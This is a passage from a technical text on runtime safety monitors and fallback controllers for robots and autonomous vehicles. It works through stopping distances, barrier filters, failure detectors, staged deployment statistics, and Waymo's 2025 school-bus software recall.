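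*GURU* (2026), a work on automating engineering operations, traces this arrangement to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who called it the Simplex architecture. Aerospace engineers call it run-time assurance. Salako and Muhammad describe a version for self-driving cars with a "doer", a "checker" and a fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the arrangement limits a learned controller's authority to situations where the safety conditions still hold, but does not make the controller verifiable.

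The monitor and the fallback can be much simpler than the planner, which makes them easier to assess. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built both for a small rover that a neural network steers along a corridor. The monitor reads only the laser scanner and runs on an isolated part of the computer with no internet access. As an obstacle gets closer, the fallback caps the speed at 1.5 metres per second, then at 1, and then stops the rover until a person releases it. To check the distances, the team drove the rover at obstacles at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. They also threw a cardboard box in front of it. The stop command came within 100 milliseconds, the time between two scans.

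### When to switch

The monitor has to act while braking can still prevent a contact. The distance it needs is that of the earlier stopping test, plus the ground covered by a person who keeps walking towards the robot at speed $V$. If the robot moves at speed $v$, reacts after a time $\tau$ and brakes at $b$, the monitor must switch before the gap falls to

$$D = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} + V\left(\tau + \frac{v}{b}\right)$$

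The 0.94 metres calculated earlier for the patient with the walking frame assumed a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. A separate monitor is likely to need longer. The latest scan may be 0.1 seconds old, the next check may be 0.1 seconds away, and the brakes may take another 0.1 seconds to engage. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, the distances are:

| Person ahead | $D$ at 0.8 m/s | $D$ at 0.25 m/s |
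|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0.56 m | 0.11 m |
| Patient with frame, 0.6 m/s | 1.22 m | 0.44 m |
| Hurrying nurse, 2 m/s | 2.76 m | 1.21 m |

If an engineer sets the switch at 1.22 metres for the patient, the robot will still be moving at nearly 0.7 metres per second when it hits the nurse. Setting it at 2.76 metres for the nurse will make the robot stop for almost everyone in a busy corridor. A speed cap that depends on distance, like the rover's, is a better compromise. Solving the equation for $v$ with the nurse's walking speed gives a cap of 0.54 metres per second at a gap of 2 metres and 0.17 at a gap of 1 metre. The monitor could instead measure how fast each person is walking, but it would then need tracking software that is harder to verify, and people can speed up after they are measured.

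The second column of distances in the table is also slightly optimistic. It assumes that a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second keeps that speed until it brakes, whereas the planner could order it to accelerate just after a check. The condition that Mitsch and colleagues proved allows for this:

$$D = \frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{Vv}{b} + \left(\frac{A}{b}+1\right)\left(\frac{A}{2}\tau^2 + \tau(v+V)\right)$$

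where $A$ is the greatest acceleration. If $A$ is 1 metre per second squared, the distance for the patient rises from 0.44 to 0.78 metres. A monitor that also blocks acceleration near people can keep the shorter distance.

### From the model to the floor

A switching condition is only as good as its figures for braking and delay. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, measured how much this matters on a wheeled robot intended for parcel delivery. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while the researchers injected faults into its main controller. Every 0.05 seconds, the monitor predicted where the robot would be a short time later and switched to a verified fallback if the fallback could not recover from there. The table gives the largest deviation from the path, in metres:

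| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Idealised model | Gazebo simulator, circular path | Physical robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 | 3.28 | 11.44 |
| 0.5 s | not run | 0.81 | 1.11 |
| 0.75 s | not run | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Predicting one control cycle ahead was enough in all 4,000 runs of the idealised model, but it failed badly on the physical robot, whose motion the model did not fully capture. In the simulator, predicting 0.5 seconds ahead worked best. With that setting, the physical robot still left the 1-metre band in 3 of 129 interventions, all with a version that switched between two fallback controllers. At 0.75 seconds, it stayed within the band in all 70 interventions.

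By the zero-failure rule, the failure rate per intervention could still be about 4 percent after 70 successes, and claim C allows only 1 percent. The hospital would need about 300 staged breaches without a harmful contact. It should also measure the stopping distance on its own floors with a loaded robot before it relies on a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

### What different monitors assume

Engineers have several ways to decide that a command is dangerous, and each depends on different assumptions:

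| Monitor | Main assumptions | What the mathematics guarantees if they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Verified monitor | Sensor errors, braking and people's speeds stay within stated limits | The robot touches nobody while it is moving |
| Barrier filter | The motion model is accurate and the robot can brake as hard as the filter demands | The robot stays within a defined safe set |
| Learned failure detector | New runs resemble the runs used to set the threshold | False alarms stay below a chosen rate |

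### Verified monitors

Mitsch and colleagues generate their monitor from the model they used in their proof. A tool called ModelPlex turns the model into a list of inequalities and proves that the model allows any command that satisfies them. At each check, the monitor compares the previous and current values of position, speed and steering. It accepts a command if the robot is braking, staying still, or accelerating while at least as far from the nearest obstacle as the proof requires. It also checks the model's assumptions, such as that no obstacle is moving faster than $V$. If any check fails, the robot stops.

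That last check is useful, but it cannot restore the guarantee. Suppose the hospital sets $V$ to 2 metres per second and a visitor runs round a corner at 3 metres per second. The monitor triggers a stop at once. If the visitor is 2.76 metres away and keeps running, the two will still collide before the robot has stopped, because the visitor alone would cover 3.3 metres in the time the robot takes to stop.

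Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, applied this approach to a neural network that drives a simulated car on a highway. They proved that a car that meets their conditions never collides with a car ahead or behind in its lane, however long the trip. An engineer can use the conditions to replace an unsafe command with a fallback, or to restrict the network to the safe action it rates highest, which interferes less with the driving. However, the simulator supplied with the task did not match the written specification, so a network trained in it learned behaviour that was unsafe in the proved model. They also found many cases in which two trained networks were unsafe.

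Some proofs cover only the decision logic. *LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people. The monitor is written in Lean, a language that can both run code and check proofs about it. It sorts each situation into one of four risk levels and picks the mildest action the rules permit. Rashid proved that it never lets the robot continue normally when the risk level is above "safe". The proofs don't cover the sensors or the choice of thresholds. They would still hold if an engineer set the stopping distance to 5 centimetres, which is far too short for the hospital robot at top speed.

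Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, set a stopping threshold of 5 centimetres for a robot that inspects nuclear sites. They verified that whenever their stop function registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers the robot as stopped. Their model checker could not express a time limit, so the proof does not rule out a collision before the robot stops. With the hospital's delay and brakes, a robot that detected a stationary object 5 centimetres away could stop before hitting it only if it was moving at less than about 14 centimetres per second. In their laboratory tests, the robot stopped every time an obstacle came within the threshold. The proof and the tests show that the stop logic works, but the hospital would still have to calculate its own threshold from its robot's speed, delay and braking.

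### Barrier filters

A barrier function is positive while the robot is inside the safe set and falls to zero at the edge. A filter built on it changes the planner's command only as much as needed to keep the function's value from falling too fast. The filter can therefore slow the robot gradually instead of braking hard as a simple monitor would.

Suppose the hospital wants a gap $g$ of at least 0.5 metres, so the barrier function is $h = g - 0.5$. The filter requires

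$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -kh$$

where $k$ sets how quickly the robot may approach the limit. The gap shrinks at $v + V$, so the condition becomes

$$v \le k(g - 0.5) - V$$

For the patient with the frame and $k$ = 1 per second, the planner may drive the robot at full speed until the gap narrows to 1.9 metres. At 1.5 metres the limit is 0.4 metres per second, and at 1.1 metres the robot must stand still.

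This filter can set speed limits that the robot cannot obey. At a gap of 1.9 metres, the limit falls at 1.4 metres per second squared, but the robot can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, so it breaks the limit immediately. Lowering $k$ to 0.7 solves the braking problem for this patient, because the limit then falls at 0.98 metres per second squared, but the robot has to start slowing at 2.5 metres. If she keeps walking after it has stopped, the formula gives a negative speed limit, which a robot that cannot safely reverse cannot satisfy.

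Jäger and colleagues list this kind of dead end among the main weaknesses of barrier filters. They add that a filter can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe set, which wears out the motors, and that for some robots the calculation may not finish in time.

Tests on real robots are encouraging but small. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026) tests a filter that uses only a colour camera. The robot had a constant command to drive straight ahead at 0.75 metres per second, close to the hospital robot's top speed. In a library and a lobby, the filter made it stop for people crossing and steer away from fixed obstacles. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed a robot's path in ten trials. The robot avoided them every time, but ten successes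 are compatible with a collision rate of up to 26 percent per trial.

In those trials the barrier value also became slightly negative for short periods, which should never happen if the model is exact. Wheel slip, late estimates of the pedestrians' positions and the delay between commands could all have caused this. The researchers had trained the filter with the radius of the robot and of each pedestrian set 5 centimetres too large, so a small negative value did not mean a collision. The hospital could add such a margin too, but it would have to measure how large the errors get. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations* is also a reminder that a filter can enforce its condition only when it computes a command.

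Speed affects how well such results apply to other robots. The robot in *Point Cloud-Based Control Barrier Functions for Model Predictive Control in Safety-Critical Navigation* (2025) avoided pedestrians who walked at about 1.2 metres per second, but its own speed was limited to 0.3 metres per second. With the hospital robot's brakes and delay, it would need a gap of 0.86 metres at that speed and 1.88 metres at 0.8 metres per second.

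*Can I join you?* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that reposition themselves around a group, treats its filter's limits on distance and acceleration as hard constraints, but calls the filter a safety intervention, not a guarantee against collisions. The hospital's safety case should use the same wording unless the manufacturer has shown that the robot can always carry out the filter's commands.

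### Learned failure detectors

Neither method helps much when nobody can write down what a dangerous command looks like, as with a network that turns camera images directly into movements. A learned failure detector is a second, smaller network that computes a risk score from the controller's internal state or outputs. Engineers choose a threshold above which the robot stops or calls for help.

Conformal prediction is a common way to choose the alarm threshold. Engineers record a set of successful runs, note the highest score in each, and set the threshold so that only a small share of those runs would have raised an alarm. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the 90th percentile. If the hospital did this with safe deliveries, about 1 in 10 later safe deliveries would trigger an alarm. A robot that makes four deliveries an hour would stop needlessly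 about once every two and a half hours.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) proves an upper limit on the probability that its detector flags a successful run as a failure, provided the run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs. The guarantee does not limit missed failures, so a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors on a robot arm working among new objects, clutter and different lighting. It scored them by F1, which combines precision and recall. For one controller, an existing detector scored 0.41, while predicting failure every time would have scored 0.73. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to the training and calibration data raised the detector's score to 0.54, still below that baseline. For a second controller, the same change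 raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

These scores are averages over nine alarm thresholds, so a well-chosen threshold might do better. Always predicting failure is also useless, because the robot would never work. But a detector that loses so much accuracy when the scene changes cannot support a claim that the monitor misses only 1 percent of dangerous commands. The hospital could add such a detector to a distance-based monitor as an extra warning.

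### Missed alarms and shared faults

If the planner makes 1 dangerous proposal per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1 percent of them, multiplying the two rates, as the safety case does, gives exactly the hospital's target. This assumes that every missed proposal ends in a harmful contact and that the monitor stops the rest in time. The calculation appears to avoid the very long tests that Butler and Finelli calculated, because each rate is high enough to measure separately. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the monitor misses 1 percent of the planner's own mistakes.

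Now suppose that 5 percent of the dangerous proposals come from a sensor fault that also blinds the monitor, such as a smear of disinfectant on the laser scanner's window. The monitor misses all of those and 1 percent of the others:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times (0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.01) = \frac{5.95}{100{,}000}$$

The rate is six times the limit, and improving the monitor's software barely helps. Even if the monitor caught every dangerous proposal except those with a shared cause, the rate would still be five times the limit. To meet the limit, fewer than 1 percent of proposals can have a shared cause, however good the monitor is.

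Giving the monitor its own sensor reduces the problem. If an ultrasonic sensor detects the person in 90 percent of the cases where the scanner cannot, the total miss rate falls from 5.95 to 1.45 percent. To bring the total below 1 percent, the monitor must also halve its misses in the cases where the scanner can detect the person. Benjumea and colleagues intended the stop function in Safe-ROS to be independent, but because of practical limits, in the prototype it shared the laser scanner and the computer with the navigation software it was supposed to check.

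Staged tests can miss a fault that affects both the planner and the monitor. Three hundred induced breaches with a clean scanner would support a miss rate of 1 percent, but they would not test the effect of disinfectant on the scanner. The assessor therefore has to list what the planner and the monitor share, including sensors, power, maps, clocks and software libraries, and disable each in turn. She should also treat the monitor as a shared component, because all 200 hospital robots would run the same one. GURU cites operating experience from nuclear plants in which software faults common to every identical copy were the main source of simultaneous failures.

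### False alarms

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm, the robot makes

$$36{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 3.6$$

needless stops an hour. Across the fleet that is 8,640 a day. In 1,000 hours, a robot would make 3,600 needless stops and about one that prevented a breach, so staff would soon assume that every stop was a false alarm. To have only one needless stop in a 12-hour shift, the false-alarm rate must be about 1 in 430,000 checks.

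Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms to one in about 2,800 hours if they were independent from one check to the next. But a reflection from a steel trolley can last for many scans, so the real improvement would be smaller. The second check also adds 0.1 seconds to the reaction time, which increases the switching distance by 14 centimetres for the patient and 28 for the nurse.

Engineers often reduce false alarms by shrinking the protected area. Nesti and colleagues kept the zones at the sides of their rover small because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They judged this acceptable because the network normally drove at no more than 1 metre per second. In a hospital corridor, a smaller side zone gives the robot less time to stop for a patient who steps out of a doorway. When the stop function in Safe-ROS intervened too often in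 simulation, the team instead changed the planner's settings to keep the robot further from obstacles. This is the better remedy if the route is wide enough.

To measure the false-alarm rate, an analyst has to work out from the logged sensor data what would have happened without each stop. Nobody can do this for 8,640 stops a day, so the hospital would have to check a random sample. Missed alarms are easier to judge, as Salako and Muhammad explain, because the logs record what happened after the monitor allowed a command.

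### Can two channels fail independently?

A monitor and a planner built by separate teams may still fail on the same inputs, so multiplying their failure rates could understate how often both fail together. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs from the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence decision. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as often as independence would predict. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

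Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, conclude that the experiment comprehensively rejected the assumption that diverse programs fail independently, although voting among three of them still helped considerably on average. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends combining different kinds of algorithm or sensor, since copies of the same design can share its faults. Combining different kinds makes common failures less likely, but it doesn't show how likely they still are.

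Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a different calculation for a complex channel A backed up by a channel B that is simple enough to be perfect, meaning that it never fails. They multiply A's failure probability by the probability that B is imperfect:

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(\text{A fails}) \times P(\text{B is imperfect})$$

Both channels can fail together only if B is imperfect, and the calculation assumes the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B contains a fault was settled when its developers finished it, so the presence of a fault does not change the chance that A fails on the next demand. An assessor can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B is imperfect without knowing how the failures of A and B are related.

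If the hospital's planner makes 1 dangerous proposal per 1,000 hours and the assessor is 99 percent sure that the monitor is perfect, the limit is again 1 in 100,000 hours. Here, though, the 1 percent is doubt about software that all 200 robots share. There is a 99 percent chance that the monitor never misses a dangerous proposal on any robot, and a 1 percent chance that it is imperfect, in which case the fleet could have as many as 2.4 harmful contacts a day.

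The assessor's estimates of the two factors can also depend on each other. Suppose she thinks the manufacturer is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, the planner makes 0.2 dangerous proposals per 1,000 hours and the monitor has a 0.2 percent chance of being imperfect. If it is careless, both figures are nine times higher. The averages are still 1 per 1,000 hours and 1 percent, but the product of the two figures averages 1.64 per 100,000 hours, which is above the target.

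A bigger obstacle for the hospital is that "perfect" has to include the sensor. No laser scanner detects every person in every posture, so the probability that the whole monitor is imperfect is close to 1, and the formula gives no benefit. The formula is more useful for narrow functions such as timing. Burns and Littlewood apply it to two channels, one whose running times engineers have measured and a simpler one whose longest running time they have calculated from the code. The hospital could use it to argue that the planner and the monitor will rarely both be late, and rely on tests for the detection of people.

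### Robots that cannot simply stop

Braking is a convenient fallback because a stationary delivery robot is usually harmless. But stopping can be dangerous even for a wheeled robot. The hospital robot could block a resuscitation team, and Benjumea and colleagues warn that their inspection robot might stop next to a hazard. For drones and legged robots, cutting the power is itself dangerous. A drone that switches off its motors 30 metres up hits the ground about two and a half seconds later at 24 metres per second.

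The fallback for such a robot is another controller that has to keep working, for example one that hovers and then lands. The monitor must switch to that controller while the robot is still in a state from which it can recover. For a drone, that state includes the battery's remaining charge. If flying to a clear landing site takes 60 seconds and descending takes 30, the monitor has to switch while at least 90 seconds of power remain, plus a margin for wind.

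Nesti and colleagues built a small example in which a motor keeps a pendulum upright. They calculated a region of angles and speeds from which a simple controller can always restore balance, and gave each state an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region. A monitor checks the index every 2 milliseconds and switches control from the neural network to the simple controller when the index reaches 1. It switches back only when the index has fallen below 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. To test the region, the team varied the model's parameters by 5 percent and sampled states at the region's edge. The simple controller recovered from all of them, although the team notes that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee.

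A two-legged robot has a similar but much more complex problem. If it behaves like an upright pendulum with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, a growing lean doubles about every 0.2 seconds. A reaction time of 0.3 seconds, acceptable for the delivery robot, could therefore leave little room for recovery. The robot may also have one foot in the air when the monitor intervenes, so the fallback has to finish the step before stopping the robot. An assessor should ask for tests that trigger the fallback at every phase of the stride, on the floors and with the loads the robot will encounter.

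### Auto GCAS

The best-known operational record of such a system comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has used on F-16 fighters since 2014. The unverified controller in this case is the pilot, who may become disoriented or lose consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its fallback is a recovery in which it rolls upright and pulls up hard. The system repeatedly predicts the path of this recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the aircraft is about to lose the room it needs to recover, the system flies the recovery and then returns control to the pilot.

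The designers required the system first to do no harm, then to stay out of the pilot's way, and only then to prevent collisions. They ranked staying out of the way above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The system therefore waits until almost the last moment to intervene.

In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness during a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. Auto GCAS pulled it out, and the pilot survived. By mid-2019 Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, had credited the system with saving seven aircraft and eight pilots.

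These cases are strong evidence that the system prevents deaths, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would almost certainly have crashed. Calculating its miss rate would also require the number of times it failed to save an aircraft that was about to hit the ground. Detection is also easier for Auto GCAS than for the hospital's monitor. Terrain is mapped and does not move, so $V$ is zero and the system can wait to intervene with little risk of a surprise. The hospital robot has to allow for a person changing direction or speeding up in the second before it stops.

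## Deploying in stages and reassessing after software changes

The hospital needs 300,000 contact-free hours to support its target, and most of those hours have to come from robots working on the wards. Releasing the robots in stages limits the harm they can do in the meantime. The operator starts with a few robots in easy conditions, then adds robots, wards and busier times of day as evidence accumulates.

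Suppose the true rate is 1 harmful contact per 10,000 hours, ten times the limit, and the robots keep working during the two weeks it takes to find the cause of the first contact. In that time, a fleet of 200 would cause three or four more contacts, while a fleet of ten would probably cause none.

However, safe operation in easy conditions is weak evidence of safety in hard ones. In the earlier example, walkers looking down were 100 times as common on the ward for elderly patients as in the laboratory wing. A month without incidents in the laboratory wing is therefore almost no evidence that the robot is safe on that ward, and each new ward needs its own small first stage.

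### Predicting the next stage from the last one

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, use conservative Bayesian inference to assess how far a stage without mishaps justifies the next. They calculate the probability that the next stretch of operation will pass without a mishap, which takes far less evidence than showing that the failure rate is below a limit. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) had already described the idea for a new type of aircraft, where confidence in the first six months with a small fleet is enough to begin, and those months then help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

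The assessor states one belief, the probability $P$ that the system has no dangerous fault at all. If it does have one, the calculation assumes the failure rate that makes the prediction worst. Let $x$ be the chance that such a faulty system would have come through its past hours without a mishap. The probability that it also comes through $k$ times as many future hours is then at least

$$\min_{0 \le x \le 1} \frac{P + (1-P)\,x^{1+k}}{P + (1-P)\,x}$$

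A moderately dangerous system is the most likely to get through the earlier stages without hurting anyone and then hurt someone in the next. A very dangerous system would already have hurt someone, and a nearly safe one would probably not hurt anyone in the next stage either.

For the hospital, let the first stage be 10 robots for 40 days, or 4,800 hours, without a harmful contact. If the assessor's prior confidence is 90 percent and she considers the next 14,400 hours, $k$ is 3. The minimum occurs at $x$ = 0.62, which corresponds to a rate of about 1 contact in 10,000 hours:

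$$\frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.62^4}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.62} \approx 0.95$$

She can be 95 percent confident that the next 14,400 hours will also be free of harmful contacts. Bishop and colleagues call this stretch the confidence horizon. Its length in days depends on how many robots share it:

| Prior confidence | Horizon in hours | Days for 10 robots | Days for 20 robots | Days for 200 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
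| 92% | 24,000 | 200 | 100 | 10 |
| 90% | 14,400 | 120 | 60 | 6 |
| 75% | 2,880 | 24 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 960 | 8 | 4 | 0.4 |

A 90 percent prior was already hard to defend for this planner, so the row for 75 percent is more realistic. Under that row, the operator can double the fleet for 12 days and then recalculate with the new total of clean hours, but can't go straight to 200 robots.

Adding robots to a fleet shortens the horizon even when nothing goes wrong. With a prior of 92 percent, a fleet of constant size has a horizon five times as long as its past operation. If the operator adds robots at a steady rate, the horizon is only 1.45 times as long as the time since the growth began, because the later months contain many more robot-hours. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a pilot fleet of 5 vehicles runs for two years, then production adds 10 vehicles a month and the horizon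 drops to 10 months. If production instead starts at 3 vehicles a month and rises to 10 a month after a year, the horizon stays above 15 months.

The method has three weaknesses in the hospital. First, no planner that works among patients has a good chance of being free of dangerous faults, so the assessor has to rely instead on a belief that the contact rate is negligible. If "negligible" means at most 1 in a million hours, the 95 percent above falls to about 94, which is tolerable for one early stage but not for a whole year. Second, the 5 percent risk applies to each stage separately, and over many stages the total can approach the assessor's full initial doubt, which is 25 percent if her prior is 75. Third, a single harmful contact invalidates the argument. Bishop and colleagues accept this for early operation, when an accident is alarming, but they say the method becomes inadequate once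 a fleet is large enough to have accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

### When to widen, pause or withdraw

The operator should write its rules before the first stage, when nobody yet has a result to defend. Breaches of the speed requirement are more useful here than contacts, because the safety case allows 100 times as many of them. The hospital might adopt these rules:

| Decision | Trigger |
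|---|---|
| Widen | At most 1 breach in 4,740 hours under the current conditions, no harmful contact, and a confidence horizon that covers the next stage |
| Pause | Any harmful contact, or 7 breaches within 3,000 hours |
| Withdraw | Two harmful contacts within 10,000 hours, or a contact whose cause nobody can find |

The first stage lasts 4,800 hours, which is just long enough for the widening rule. A fleet at the limit of 1 breach per 1,000 hours has a 5 percent chance of passing, and a fleet with one-fifth of that breach rate has a 75 percent chance. Requiring 3,000 hours with no breach would give the first fleet the same 5 percent chance but would lower the second fleet's chance to 55 percent.

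A fleet at the breach limit would trigger the pause by chance in about 3 percent of 3,000-hour periods, and a fleet with three times as many breaches would trigger it in nearly 80 percent. The withdrawal rule is deliberately hard to trigger. A fleet that just meets the contact target has about a 1 in 200 chance of two contacts in 10,000 hours, so two contacts are strong evidence that a fleet misses the target. But at full size the fleet accumulates 10,000 hours in about four days, so the operator would also need a rule for longer periods.

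A pause doesn't have to stop every robot. If a robot hits someone in a lift lobby, the operator can keep the fleet out of lift lobbies and let deliveries continue elsewhere, as long as the cause is specific to lobbies.

### Why a software change can void the record

All these calculations assume that past and future hours come from the same system. A small edit can break this assumption. Lowering the clearance weight from 0.4 to 0.1 made the hospital robot drive at the patient instead of around her.

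Changes can also cause harm through parts that nobody edited. Suppose the robot has a feature that moves it out of a doorway when it blocks a resuscitation team. An update then replaces the software that predicts where people will walk. With the new predictions, the robot more often classifies itself as blocking someone, and it drives off while a patient is leaning on its lid. The doorway feature is old and has no recorded incidents, and the new predictor may be more accurate than the previous one.

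Discarding the whole record after every update would be safe but impractical. The full fleet needs 125 days to complete the test, so a manufacturer that updates the software every month would never finish it.

### Arguing from the old version to the new

The alternative is to argue that the new version is no worse than the old one. If that is true, Bishop and colleagues point out, the assessor can count the old version's clean hours as if the new version had driven them, and any error will be on the pessimistic side. If she is 95 percent sure that the old version met the target but only 90 percent sure that the new one is no worse, she can be at least 85 percent sure that the new one meets the target. More hours with the old version can raise this figure to 90 percent at most.

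Zhao and colleagues built such partial beliefs about the rates before and after a change into conservative Bayesian inference. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies this method to a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer in the same city. The assessor is 90 percent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter, because hazardous conditions make up 9 percent of summer scenarios and 14 percent of winter ones. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding 1,000 failure-free winter ones raises her confidence from 84 to 90 percent that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000. About 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would have the same effect, and further winter driving adds little.

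In that example the software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Weather records can support a belief that summer is easier. For an update, the assessor has to produce the equivalent evidence herself, by testing each assumption behind "no worse":

| Assumption | Test |
|---|---|
| The new version will meet the same mix of people and places | Compare counts of meetings by ward, gait and distance for the two versions |
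| It causes no more harm in those meetings | Run both versions on the same recorded and simulated meetings, and examine each one where only the new version breaches the requirement |
| Unchanged features still behave as before | Repeat the tests of every feature that uses the changed part's output |
| The old record is complete | Compare the robots' logs with the wards' incident book |

The second test should report patients with walking frames separately, because a version that is safer on average can still be worse for them. The operator also needs a live comparison, because people in recordings don't react to the robot. After the early stages, the operator could run the new version on half the fleet and the old version on the rest. If the old version has 1 breach per 1,000 hours and the new one has 2, the comparison has a nearly 90 percent chance of detecting the difference within 20 days.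 Detecting a doubling of harmful contacts from the target rate would take about 100 times as long, or more than five years. A claim that the new version causes no more injuries therefore depends on the link between breaches and contacts in claim C, and the update may have changed that link too.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless cars provide a documented case of a faulty update. American school buses have a stop arm, a sign that swings out while children get on or off, and in Texas other drivers must remain stopped until the bus withdraws its signals. Waymo's software already had a feature that kept its cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted the behaviour of other road users. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was obstructing the bus or another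 priority vehicle, and the car drove past the extended arm.

Most of the following dates come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American regulator of vehicle safety:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | First known event, which Waymo's own monitoring identifies |
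| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all affected cars in steps |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix worked |

No car hit anyone in these events. But eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout, and NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that the fleet drove about two million miles a week.

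Violations continued after the fix. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the Austin school district (Austin ISD), reports 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of those cars may not yet have received them. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school. Waymo refused and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the count had reached 24 by mid-January.

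We can't tell from the Austin numbers whether the fix helped. There were five more violations in eight weeks, compared with the 12 that the old rate would have produced. But if holidays closed the schools for three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced only seven or eight, and a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

At least one later violation had a different cause, and a better predictor would not have prevented it. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

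The inquiry of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles and will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, as Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports. Opening it is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, but the period after the fix was also much longer than the eight weeks before it, so the weekly rate could still have fallen. For instance, 12 incidents in the first 8 weeks and 20 in the next 50 would be a fall from 1.5 a week to 0.4. Outsiders can't calculate the real rates because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March.

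### Which check could have caught it

A small first stage would probably have missed the fault. Suppose the whole fleet had about two violations a week, slightly more than the district counted in Austin alone. If Waymo had run the August release on 5 percent of its cars for four weeks, it would have had a 1 in 3 chance of seeing at least one violation.

A few staged tests might also have missed the original fault. It appeared only when the software calculated that the car was in another vehicle's way, so a test with a parked bus and no other traffic might never have triggered it. In early December the Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test with two cars, and two or three more violations followed, according to School Transportation News.

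The most promising check compares the two releases on recorded encounters with stopped school buses, against the written requirement that the car must not move off while the stop arm is out. According to Waymo's filing, this failure appeared only with the August release, so the old version should have passed encounters that the new one failed. A tester would need to check this requirement even though the update concerned prediction rather than buses, which is why it makes sense to repeat the tests of every feature that uses the changed part's output.

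Faster action after release would also have helped. Waymo took 38 days from the first known event to decide on a fix. Under a rule like the hospital's, a car driving past a school bus's stop arm would have triggered a pause, and Waymo could have gone back to the previous release or kept its cars away from school buses while it investigated. Going back to an old release restores the faults that the new one fixed, so an operator should decide in advance which new faults justify it.

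### Shrinking the operating domain during a repair

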